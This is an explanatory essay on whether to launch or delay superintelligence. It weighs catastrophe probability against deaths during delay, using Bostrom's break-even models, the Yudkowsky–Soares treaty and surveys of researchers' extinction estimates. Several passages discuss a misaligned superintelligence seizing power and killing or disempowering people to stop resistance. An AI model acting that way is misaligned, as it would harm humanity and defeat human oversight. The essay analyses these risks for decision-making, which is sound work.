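# Launching or delaying advanced AI: how the risk of catastrophe is weighed against the cost of waiting

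## The choice and the terms in which it is argued

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. If they succeed and things go well, such a system could speed up medicine enough to end most disease, and perhaps aging too. If things go badly, it could kill everyone. Whoever decides whether to put it into use can either accept the danger now to get the benefits, or wait until the danger has shrunk and go without the benefits in the meantime. Doctors and engineers regularly face the same kind of choice on a much smaller scale.

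Suppose, using invented figures, that a system is ready today and its developers think it has a 20% chance of killing everyone. They expect five more years of safety research to lower that to 10%. They can launch now, launch after the five years, or never launch. But people would die during the wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts daily deaths from disease, aging and other causes at 170,000. At that rate, about 310 million people would die over the five years, some of whom the technology might have saved.

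People often argue as if the only options were to launch advanced AI now or never. Because it could also be launched later, showing that launching today beats never launching doesn't establish that today is the right day, and showing that launching today would be reckless doesn't establish that the technology should be given up. Both sides accept this. Bostrom compares now with never only as a first step before he turns to timing. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to a book he wrote with Nate Soares in favor of a global ban.

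### Expected value

People usually compare such options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a woman has $30 and can stake it on a bet that pays $100 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise. The bet has an expected value of 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $0 = $80, while keeping the money is worth $30. Betting has the higher expected value until the chance of losing reaches 70%, her break-even risk, where the two options are equal because 0.3 × $100 = $30.

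The bookmaker now also offers her a 90% chance of winning if she bets next year instead and pays a $5 fee, win or lose. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × $100 − $5 = $85. Betting today is still much better than keeping the money, but it is now the wrong choice because waiting is better still. If the fee were $15, waiting would be worth only $75 and she should bet today. She can therefore use a break-even risk to decide whether betting is better than never betting, but not to decide when to bet.

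Expected value is an average, and no single bet will pay her $80. If she needs the $30 for this week's food, she may sensibly keep it, because the first $30 matters more to her than the next $70. Theorists can account for this by measuring outcomes by their value to her instead of in dollars. Assigning a value to the death of everyone is harder, and much of the dispute is about what that value should be.

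### The terms

*Superintelligence* is AI that is far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Many writers also use the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually for AI that can do roughly everything a capable human can. Bostrom declines to define either term precisely because, he says, his argument doesn't depend on where the line falls. Yudkowsky and Soares need a definition because they want to outlaw superintelligence, and their draft treaty defines it as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition leaves open whether a system would use that ability, so someone can accept it and still think the risk is small.

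A *launch* is the deployment of superintelligence at scale, which the models treat as one event on one date. Real deployment would more likely be a long series of releases and upgrades. Bostrom acknowledges this and expects the reasoning to carry over. But treating launch as a single event puts all the danger in one moment, which leaves out the possibility that people could see a warning sign partway through and stop.

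The *catastrophe probability*, *p*, is the chance that a launch at a given date kills everyone. An *existential catastrophe* is broader. Bostrom (2003) defined it in *Astronomical Waste* as any outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If AI systems permanently took control and left people alive but powerless, that would be an existential catastrophe, but *p* would not include it. A permanent ban on advanced AI might also qualify if it kept humanity from reaching most of its potential.

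*State risk* is danger that builds up for as long as one stays in some condition. Asteroids are a standard example, because the longer humanity lives on one planet without a way to deflect them, the likelier it is that a large one hits. A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a harm occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of harm is a little under 10% within ten years and about 40% within fifty. *Step risk* comes from making a transition, and one incurs it once, however long one waits beforehand. Launching superintelligence is mostly a step risk, so delay reduces the danger only if somebody uses the time to make the system safer. Meanwhile, the state risks from other sources, such as war and engineered disease, continue to build up, and together these are called the *background risk*.

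The choice also depends on whose interests count. On the *person-affecting view*, as the term is used here, only people who already exist matter to the decision, and extinction would be terrible because some eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. On the *impersonal view*, the lives of all possible future people count too, so the loss would also include every life that might have come later. The two views also weigh delay differently, because many people alive today would die during a fifty-year wait, though humanity might survive it.

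A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which benefits count for less because they come later. At 3% a year, a benefit ten years off counts for about 74% of the same benefit today, and one fifty years off for about 23%. One reason people discount is that they may not live to enjoy the benefit. Bostrom leaves that reason out of his rate because he models the risk of dying separately and would otherwise count it twice. His rate therefore covers only pure impatience, a preference for sooner over later for its own sake.

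### Five quantities

The bet contains, in miniature, everything that a model of the launch decision needs.

| Quantity | In the bet | In the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability | 20% chance of losing | Chance that a launch today kills everyone |
| How fast it falls with waiting | From 20% to 10% in a year | Proportion by which a year of safety work cuts that chance |
| What a year of waiting costs | The $5 fee | Deaths and suffering that the technology would have prevented, plus a year of background risk |
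| Value of success | $100 | The longer or better lives that follow a good launch |
| Value of life without the technology | $30 | The lives people would lead if nobody launched |

The second row is the *rate of safety progress*. At 10% a year, a 20% probability of catastrophe falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two, so each further year lowers it by less. The developers who hoped to halve their risk in five years were assuming a rate of about 13%.

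For the last two rows, many authors use the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), a measure from health economics that counts a year in good health as one and a year in pain or disability as less. This puts a longer life and a better life on the same scale. The scale works tolerably well for people who exist, but someone who takes the impersonal view must also decide how much it matters that a person comes to exist at all, which health economists have not had to measure.

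Two people can agree on the probability of catastrophe and still reach opposite conclusions because they fill in the other rows differently. They often differ on the bottom row, and this explains why the two best-known analogies for the decision seem to describe different situations.

### Russian roulette or surgery

In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compare developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". With one round in six chambers, a player has about a 17% chance of dying. If "almost every chamber" means five in six, the risk is about 83%. Hunt and Yampolskiy reason that to control an AI, people must be able to explain and predict its choices and check those explanations and predictions, and that nobody could do this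 for a mind far beyond their own.

Russian roulette is foolish because a player who puts the gun down walks away unharmed. If he had little to win, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of death would be too high. Hunt and Yampolskiy openly make the same assumption about AI, writing that "There's no hurry to develop superintelligence." They assume that almost nothing is lost by waiting.

Bostrom thinks the analogy is misplaced for this reason. He instead compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, she can expect to live a few more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of death. With it, she might die during surgery or gain many years in better health. She could also wait in the hope of finding a more skillful surgeon, but her heart might fail first. Declining the operation therefore does not free her from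 the risk of death. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

The surgery analogy improves on roulette because it has room for all three options and accounts for the harm of waiting. It also favors one view of whose interests count. Everyone now alive is roughly in the patient's position, but humanity as a whole is not obviously so, because new people replace those who die. Bostrom says that humanity faces a continuing existential risk that looks set to increase as other powerful technologies arrive. That would make the species a patient too, but how sick it is would be much less certain than the mortality of individuals. The analogy best fits the person-affecting view, which Bostrom adopts in the paper.

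The analogy also leaves out other treatments. Yudkowsky points to gene therapy, cancer vaccines, narrow AI tools for medicine, and preserving brains until doctors can restore their owners. Nobody has yet revived a person from a preserved brain, so that last option may not work. The others are ordinary medical research, and to the extent that they work, they improve life without superintelligence, so people lose less by waiting for it. Yudkowsky also argues that delay wouldn't add deaths, because superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". This argument is decisive if catastrophe is nearly certain, as he believes, but not if the risk is 20%, because those people would then have a four in five chance of living.

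Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, uses the roulette image to make a different complaint. ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice* records him in 2024 objecting to private companies that play the game "with the entire human race for private gain". In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that for governments to allow this was "a total dereliction of duty", as Tristan Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. In Russell's version of the image, the companies are pointing the gun at other people. Comparing the choice to heart surgery instead does not answer his objection, however much harm waiting would do, because a heart patient consents to an operation on herself.

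### A ban without an end date

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop its development worldwide. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they published on the book's website, would ban every country from developing superintelligence or permitting work that materially advances toward it. The treaty "shall be of unlimited duration". The parties would review it every three years, and an international agency could adjust technical limits in between, but any one country could block a change to the main text. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, after giving up or disabling its large clusters of AI chips.

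Yudkowsky writes that he and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, also on the book's website, describes one possible route. Biotechnology would raise the intelligence of some researchers, who would then spend years or decades on the alignment problem, which is how to build AI that reliably pursues the aims its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure that this would work and want people to explore other routes too.

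So they intend a *delay*, a postponement that is meant to end, while the treaty's text sets up an *indefinite delay*, with no date or condition for lifting the ban. They left this open on purpose. Their notes to the draft treaty say that countries could also try to agree on how AI development should eventually continue, but that this would be an additional, difficult step and is not needed to stop the race. They add that treaties of unlimited duration do not always last. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on such terms in 1987, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

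Anyone weighing the proposal has to guess how long the ban would last, because the proposal gives no number. For a seventy-year-old, a forty-year ban and a permanent one are nearly the same unless medicine improves a great deal by other means, but on the impersonal view they are very different. The word "pause" can mislead in the opposite way, by making a halt that may be permanent sound temporary. Hunt and Yampolskiy call for a pause, but they also hold that the control problem can't be solved even in principle. If so, it is hard to see what would ever end the pause.

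### How the argument developed

Bostrom has written about this trade-off for more than twenty years. *Astronomical Waste* asked what humanity loses when advanced technology arrives late, and whether to prioritize speed or safety, first on an impersonal view and then on a person-affecting one. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished state risks from step risks. In 2020 economists began to model the trade-off formally. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) studied existential risk in a growing economy, and Charles Jones (2024) studied a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that raises growth at a constant yearly risk of extinction. Damon Binder (2021) published a minimal model of timing that weighs accumulating state risk against the one-off risk of the launch. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a ban to general readers in 2025, and Bostrom answered them the following year with models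 that count only people now alive, leaving the impersonal view for later work.

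## What a "probability of catastrophe" refers to, and what the estimates are

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused AI companies of gambling with humanity's future. Other researchers then said publicly how likely they thought it was that AI would kill everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

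These three estimates measure different quantities, and none of them is *p*, which in the models means the chance that a launch on a given date kills everyone.

### Which event, by when, and on what condition

The estimates differ most in which event they refer to. In the same week, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. But Christiano's words would also fit a world in which AI systems rule and everyone survives, which *p* leaves out.

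Other definitions require far less than either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered the same questions over several rounds. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a threshold that Covid-19 passed by killing more than seven million people. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* then reported the result as a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI, although the experts had rated each risk separately. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and later checks their accuracy, chose a threshold in between when it asked about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people.

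Time frames are just as easy to misreport. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article uses "this decade", which has about four years left. At a constant hazard rate, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 4% over four.

A forecast also combines how likely a launch is with how dangerous it would be, and a decision-maker has to separate the two. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the average expert gave a 28% chance that AI would still be only a useful assisting technology in 2030, though a commenter disputes this reading of the answers. Someone who expects slow progress may give extinction by 2030 a very low probability without believing that superintelligence is safe. Readers commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* similarly argued that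 some optimistic forecasts probably assume governments will ban or curb the technology, and that much of the chance of survival may come from AI never becoming superhuman.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on how good life would be with a successful launch of superintelligence and with no launch, and both put the break-even risk at 30%. Both say the risk from AI is 20%. Ana means that a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, so she prefers launching to never launching. Ben means that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone this century. He thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will launch superintelligence in that time, and that no weaker AI could kill everyone. His risk given a launch is therefore 20% ÷ 50% = 40%, so he prefers never launching.

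The correction can also lower an estimate. If Ben's 20% referred to a launch today but covered every way of losing control, and he thought everyone would survive in half of those cases, his *p* would be 10% and he would be keener to launch than Ana.

They might also assume different amounts of safety work. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes this explicit by writing the risk as a function of spending:

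δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the extinction risk if nobody spends anything on reducing it, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, *x* is spending per person, *N* is the number of people, and α measures how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1% over a decade and φ is one half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk and leave 0.75%, while unlimited spending would leave 0.5%. Two people who agree on these values could therefore give estimates of 1% and 0.5% solely because they assume different amounts of spending.

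### If AI takes over, how many people die?

In a footnote, Bostrom interprets *p* more generally as the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. A 20% chance that all eight billion people die, a 40% chance that half of them die, and the certain death of 1.6 billion then all count as a *p* of 20%. The three are equally bad for someone who cares only about her own survival and has no idea whether she would be among the dead.

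Most people would not treat the three cases alike. Many would refuse to let 1.6 billion people die for certain so that the rest could live longer. On the impersonal view, the first case is by far the worst, because in the other two the survivors could still have descendants. The expected fraction is therefore adequate for calculating the life expectancy of people alive now, but it does not distinguish a terrible loss from the end of humanity.

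In his next footnote, Bostrom says it is far from certain that a *misaligned* superintelligence, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, would kill everyone. He cites Christiano, Katja Grace and Ryan Greenblatt. The main argument for survival is that a system with the resources of a whole planet, and perhaps of others, could keep humanity alive with a tiny share of them, so even a slight concern for people might be enough. But the system might have no concern for people at all, or it might kill them while taking power, to stop them from resisting, or as a side effect of using the land and energy they depend on. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares describes "literally everyone on the planet dying" as the most likely outcome.

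Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so the disagreement is about what goals a future system would have and how it would take control. People could survive a takeover, so the tolerable probability of one can be higher than the tolerable probability of extinction. How much higher depends on how the survivors would live. Bostrom says the tolerable probability of a takeover could plausibly be as high as 100%.

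In the earlier bet, success was worth 100, life without the technology 30, and death nothing. With those values, the break-even risk is 70% if a takeover kills everyone. A second case is a takeover that kills half of all people.

| How survivors live after a takeover | Value of a certain takeover | Break-even probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| As well as after a successful launch | 50 | None; launching is always better |
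| As they would have without the technology | 15 | 82% |
| In a condition no better than death | 0 | 70% |
| In a condition worse than death, valued at −20 | −10 | 64% |

The first row gives Bostrom's result, which assumes that a system that seized power against its makers' wishes would still provide the medicine and prosperity people hoped for. If it only leaves the survivors alone, the break-even point rises by 12 points but stays well below 100%. On the impersonal view, even the first row may be too generous, because humanity could have permanently lost control of its future.

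### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest survey of AI researchers about these outcomes. It published the fourth round in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake.

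The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It doesn't specify a date, whether anyone launches superintelligence, or how much effort goes into safety. The table compares the answers with those from three other groups.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
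| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 5% | 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) |
| Audience at a Harvard event, beforehand | The same, with the word "unimpeded" added | Between 40% and 60% | 50.5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
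| Four groups of experts, 2012–13 | Existential catastrophe, given AI that can do most human jobs | Not given | 18% | Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* |

In the 2024 round, AI Impacts used three versions of the question. Across all three, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania quotes a survey of the same date in which the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. He concludes that a layperson cannot simply defer to the experts because they have not agreed on anything. He seems right about the number, but less so about whether the danger deserves attention, since about half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put the probability at 10% or higher.

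None of these averages can serve directly as *p* in a model. One would have to lower the 18.3% to exclude cases in which people lose power but live, and raise it to exclude futures in which nobody launches. For a launch today, one would have to raise it again, because respondents presumably expected some safety work first. The survey data don't show which corrections are larger.

Most individual estimates from inside the companies are at or above the survey's median. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he finds absurdly high. NDTV reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable. Company leaders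 including Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a 2023 statement that compared the "risk of extinction from AI" to pandemics and nuclear war but gave no probability.

Economists sometimes assume a much lower probability. Jones uses 1% as a deliberately cautious benchmark for working out how much to spend on safety, though he also cites the higher survey figures. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, relays the view that the Forecasting Research Institute's panels are the best available attempt at prediction. Bloomberg itself concluded that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

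### How far selection and wording move the answers

The Harvard audience's mean estimate was three times the AI researchers' on nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap mainly to who chose to attend, but also to the added word, the use of fixed answer options instead of free numeric answers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The interviews with Irving and Nanda have a similar selection problem. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that largely shares Coxon's view, found its interviewees through its own contacts, and acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that safety staff are overrepresented.

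The same thing happened in the older survey. Müller and Bostrom found a mean of 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 8% among the most cited AI authors, and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. The overall 18% depended heavily on how many people from each group replied. It nearly matches the figure for 2024, but the questions and samples were different, so the match is a coincidence and does not show that opinion stayed the same.

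A 10% response rate could distort the AI Impacts survey in the same way. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their true share among those invited would then be about 26% instead of 51%, which would still leave thousands of published researchers with that view. The survey probably also has an error in the other direction, or at least an important gap, because researchers at the leading companies publish less than they used to, so AI Impacts reaches fewer of them. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method's robustness because of misunderstandings.

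Question wording has a smaller but still visible effect on the risk figures. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing itself. The strongest evidence that researchers lack settled views comes from another part of the 2024 survey. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098. The two questions differ, but not by enough to explain a 56-year gap.

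Some critics think the numbers should be ignored. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Nobody can check an extinction forecast against a record of past extinctions, so she is right that these numbers are not measurements. But a decision-maker who ignores them still has to act as if *p* had some value, and treating it as zero is also a forecast. Criticism of the particular steps to disaster is more useful. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, argues in the same article that building a working pathogen requires exact materials, conditions and ordering, so most attempts would fail.

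### When the average is enough

The estimates vary so widely that a careful person will be unsure what *p* is. If she must either launch now or never launch, and decides by expected value alone, she needs only the mean of her estimates.

Suppose she thinks *p* is equally likely to be 2% or 38%. If success is worth 100 and catastrophe nothing, launching is worth 98 in the first case and 62 in the second. The average is 80, which is also what launching would be worth if she knew that *p* was exactly 20%. In general, where *V* is the value of success and E means the average over her uncertainty,

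E[(1 − *p*)*V*] = (1 − E[*p*])*V*

Each extra percentage point of risk reduces the expected value of launching by the same amount, so high and low guesses cancel out. The rule assumes that *V* doesn't change with *p*. If AI brings greater benefits in worlds where it is easy to make safe, launching is worth somewhat more than the formula gives.

Someone who trusted every researcher in the 2024 survey equally, and ignored the problems with the question, should use the mean of about 18% rather than the median of 10%. The quarter of respondents who answered 25% or more contribute at least 6.5 points of that mean. Trusting everyone equally may not be justified, though, because a few very high answers from people with poor reasons could raise the mean a good deal.

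A decision-maker who can wait needs to know how *p* will change over time as well as its mean today. Suppose Ana is sure that *p* is 20% and that safety work cuts it by a tenth of its current value each year. After five years it will be 11.8%. Ben's mean is also 20%, but he thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk is 2% and research will soon remove it. If it is hard, the risk is 38% and research won't reduce it. After five years his mean will still be 19%. Waiting five years therefore lowers the risk by about eight percentage points on Ana's estimate, but by only one on Ben's.

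Uncertainty about the pace of safety work matters even if everyone agrees that the risk today is 20%. Suppose safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year. If that percentage is equally likely to be zero or 20%, the expected risk after five years is 13.3%, compared with 11.8% if it is known to be 10%. If people could learn during the wait which rate was correct, they could launch in one case and hold back in the other.

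### Why the fall matters more than the level

In the bet, waiting a year cost $5 and the prize was $100, so waiting was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing by more than five percentage points. A fall from 20% to 10% is worth $10, and so is a fall from 60% to 50%. If the chance of losing is 80% and never changes, the woman has no reason to wait, though she has a good reason not to bet at all.

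The level of risk matters indirectly. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the first year lowers a 50% risk by five percentage points but a 5% risk by only half a point. Waiting also does less harm when *p* is high, because the people who die in the meantime lose only a small chance of being saved. But if part of the risk can't be removed, as in Jones's formula, a high risk may fall very little. A decision-maker needs to know how much lower the risk would be after another year or five years of work.

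The extinction questions in these surveys ask only how likely extinction is. Williams went further by attaching a condition to his 70% estimate. If he had also estimated the risk with regulation and a coordinated slowdown, the difference between the two estimates would have been more useful for deciding whether to delay than either one alone.

Surveys provide some indirect evidence about what researchers expect delay to achieve. Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that research on reducing AI risks should get more priority, which suggests that most researchers think such work can help. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favor slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But a researcher could want to stop because she thinks time will make AI safer or because she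 thinks it never will, and these beliefs justify different kinds of delay. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% and expects five years of work to halve it has a stronger reason to wait those five years than one who puts it at 40% and expects it to stay there.

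## Launch now or never: the break-even risk for people alive today

Bostrom uses a go/no-go model to compare launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Under his starting assumptions, the break-even risk for people alive today is about 97%.

### Where the 97% comes from

Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years with it. A launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once and otherwise succeeds. It raises life expectancy if

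(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is the same as

*p* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a 50% risk of catastrophe, launching gives people an average of 700 more years of life. At 90%, everyone dies on the day of the launch in nine cases out of ten, but the average is still 140 years.

Both lifespans are rough estimates. Bostrom gets the 40 years by taking life expectancy at birth, about 73 years worldwide, subtracting the median age of a little over 30, and rounding. That probably understates the years people have left, since anyone who has reached 30 has survived childhood. But with 50 years instead of 40, the break-even risk would still be 96%.

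The 1,400-year figure comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which Bostrom puts at 0.05% to 0.08% a year. He supposes that medicine could keep everyone at that rate for life. If 0.07% of people die each year, the average remaining life is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, just as a machine with a one-in-ten chance of breaking each year lasts ten years on average. People would still die, mostly from accidents and other external causes. About 7% would die within the first century and half within 970 years.

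The same reasoning gives a general formula. At a constant hazard rate *m*, the average remaining life is 1/*m*. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be how good a year of life is in each case. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*p* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and equal quality of life before and after the launch, the break-even risk is the same 97% as before. If life after the launch were twice as good, it would be nearly 99%. Both quality weights have to be positive, so the formula cannot represent survivors whose lives are worse than death.

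Bostrom means that, given these assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable. He built his later models because this one omits so much, and he writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he heads his table of these cut-offs "Acceptable AI-risk", so he is partly to blame if readers think he considers those risks acceptable.

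### How much the number moves

The 97% break-even risk depends mostly on how many years of life a successful launch would add. Bostrom also considers a launch that adds only 20 years, perhaps because aging itself turns out to be impossible to stop. People would then have 60 years left instead of 40, and the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Discounting future years also lowers the break-even risk. Bostrom uses discount rates only to find the best launch date, but his formulas also imply how discounting affects the choice between now and never. With a constant risk of death *m* and a discount rate ρ, the rest of a person's life is worth 1/(*m* + ρ) years instead of 1/*m*. At 3%, which Bostrom calls a medium rate, 40 years of remaining life are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 are worth about 33. Success is then worth less than twice as much as never launching, instead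 of 35 times as much, and the break-even risk falls to about 44%. It would be 61% at a discount rate of 1.5% and 32% at 5%.

At a 3% discount rate, how long people live after the launch hardly affects the break-even risk. Even if they never died, their lives would be worth only 33.3 discounted years, and the break-even risk would rise from 44% to 45%. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year life expectancy conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or allow people to keep backup copies of their minds. That is a fair point in the original model, without discounting.

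For someone who discounts, the quality of life after the launch matters much more. The break-even risk rises from 44% to about 72% if life is twice as good as now, and to 94% if it is ten times as good. It isn't obvious what "twice as good" means, though, because on the usual QALY scale a year in good health already counts as one, so a healthy person's life can't become twice as good. If people today averaged 0.8 and medicine raised everyone to 1, the break-even risk would be only 55%. A doubling has to come from things the scale doesn't measure, such as wealth, freedom, or pleasures nobody has had yet.

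A third adjustment accounts for the possibility that a life 35 times as long may be less than 35 times as valuable. Economists often model diminishing value by raising a quantity, here the length of a life, to a power below 1. With a power of 0.74, the longer life is worth about 14 times as much, and the break-even risk without discounting is 1 − (40/1,400)^0.74, or about 93%. With a power of 0.1, the longer life is worth only 1.4 times as much and the break-even risk is about 30%.

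Bostrom takes 0.74 from the middle of health economists' estimated range of 0.65 to 0.85. In the appendix, he applies it to discounted years and assumes that life after the launch is twice as good. The table combines the three adjustments. All its figures are calculated from his formulas and compare 40 years of remaining life with 1,400.

| How value rises with length of life | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good |
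|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 97% | 44% | 72% |
| To the power 0.74 | 93% | 35% | 61% |
| To the power 0.1 | 30% | 6% | 12% |

Bostrom's fuller assumptions give a break-even risk lower than 93%. It is 61% in his main case, shown in the right-hand column, and about 69% when he uses an exponential curve as a check.

The adjustments may overlap. A survey respondent may put a low value on her distant years because they are distant or because she would already have lived many others. If the estimates of 0.65 to 0.85 already include some impatience, discounting on top of them counts it twice, and the break-even risk should be somewhat higher than 61%.

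AI researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 18% on average, which is below seven of the nine break-even risks in the table. Even if the whole 18% were a risk of death, launching would be better for people alive today than never launching under most of these assumptions. The two exceptions combine discounting with a very low value for extra years. A 50% risk would be below only four of the nine, so a pessimist about safety would still have to decide how to value a long life before choosing between launching and never launching.

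### Would long lives follow a launch?

In all these calculations, the death rate falls on the day of the launch. Bostrom imagines superintelligence helping doctors regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and kill every tumor cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. In a November 2026 interview, he said that people who didn't age might live 1,200 to 1,400 years, and called this perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* notes that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence for such lifespans.

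Research on aging has not come close to extending human life to 1,400 years. NDTV's *Humans Could Live For 1,400 Years* describes work on resetting the biological state of cells, on drugs that clear out cells that have stopped dividing, and on restoring the thymus, an organ of the immune system. The longest verified human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, since the premise is that it would far outperform today's researchers. But the 1,400-year figure rests on an argument about what intelligence can achieve, not on any treatment that doctors have seen work.

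Even a treatment that works takes time to reach people. Bostrom himself argues that AI systems just short of superintelligence would probably not lower death rates quickly, because new medicines have to go through long clinical trials and then spread across the world. A superintelligence might shorten the trials, perhaps by predicting the results, but it would still have to produce the treatments and get them to eight billion people.

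If the death rate stayed the same for 20 years after a successful launch and then dropped, Bostrom's constant death rate implies that about 40% of the people alive at the launch would die before the treatments came. Without discounting, this delay would lower the break-even risk only from 97% to 95%, because the survivors would still live so long. With 3% discounting, the break-even risk would fall from 44% to 21%.

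Doubts about whether the treatments would come at all have a similar effect. If a safe launch has only a one in ten chance of leading to 1,400-year lives, and people otherwise live as long as they do now, the average after a successful launch is 176 years. The break-even risk is 77% without discounting, but 7% with a 3% discount rate. The same holds if the treatments certainly come but only a tenth of people get them. Someone who values all her future years equally can therefore be quite skeptical about life extension and still find that a launch raises her life expectancy. Someone who discounts at 3% has to be fairly confident in life extension, or expect life to get much better in other ways.

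### Is a very long life worth that much more?

Bostrom offers a thought experiment against his own first model. He thinks few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them at once on tails. They might refuse even if heads also came with $10,000 or an extra year of life. If the value of life were proportional to its length, someone with 40 years left would be indifferent to the plain flip, since an even chance of 80 years or none gives an average of 40 years, and should accept the flip with the extra year.

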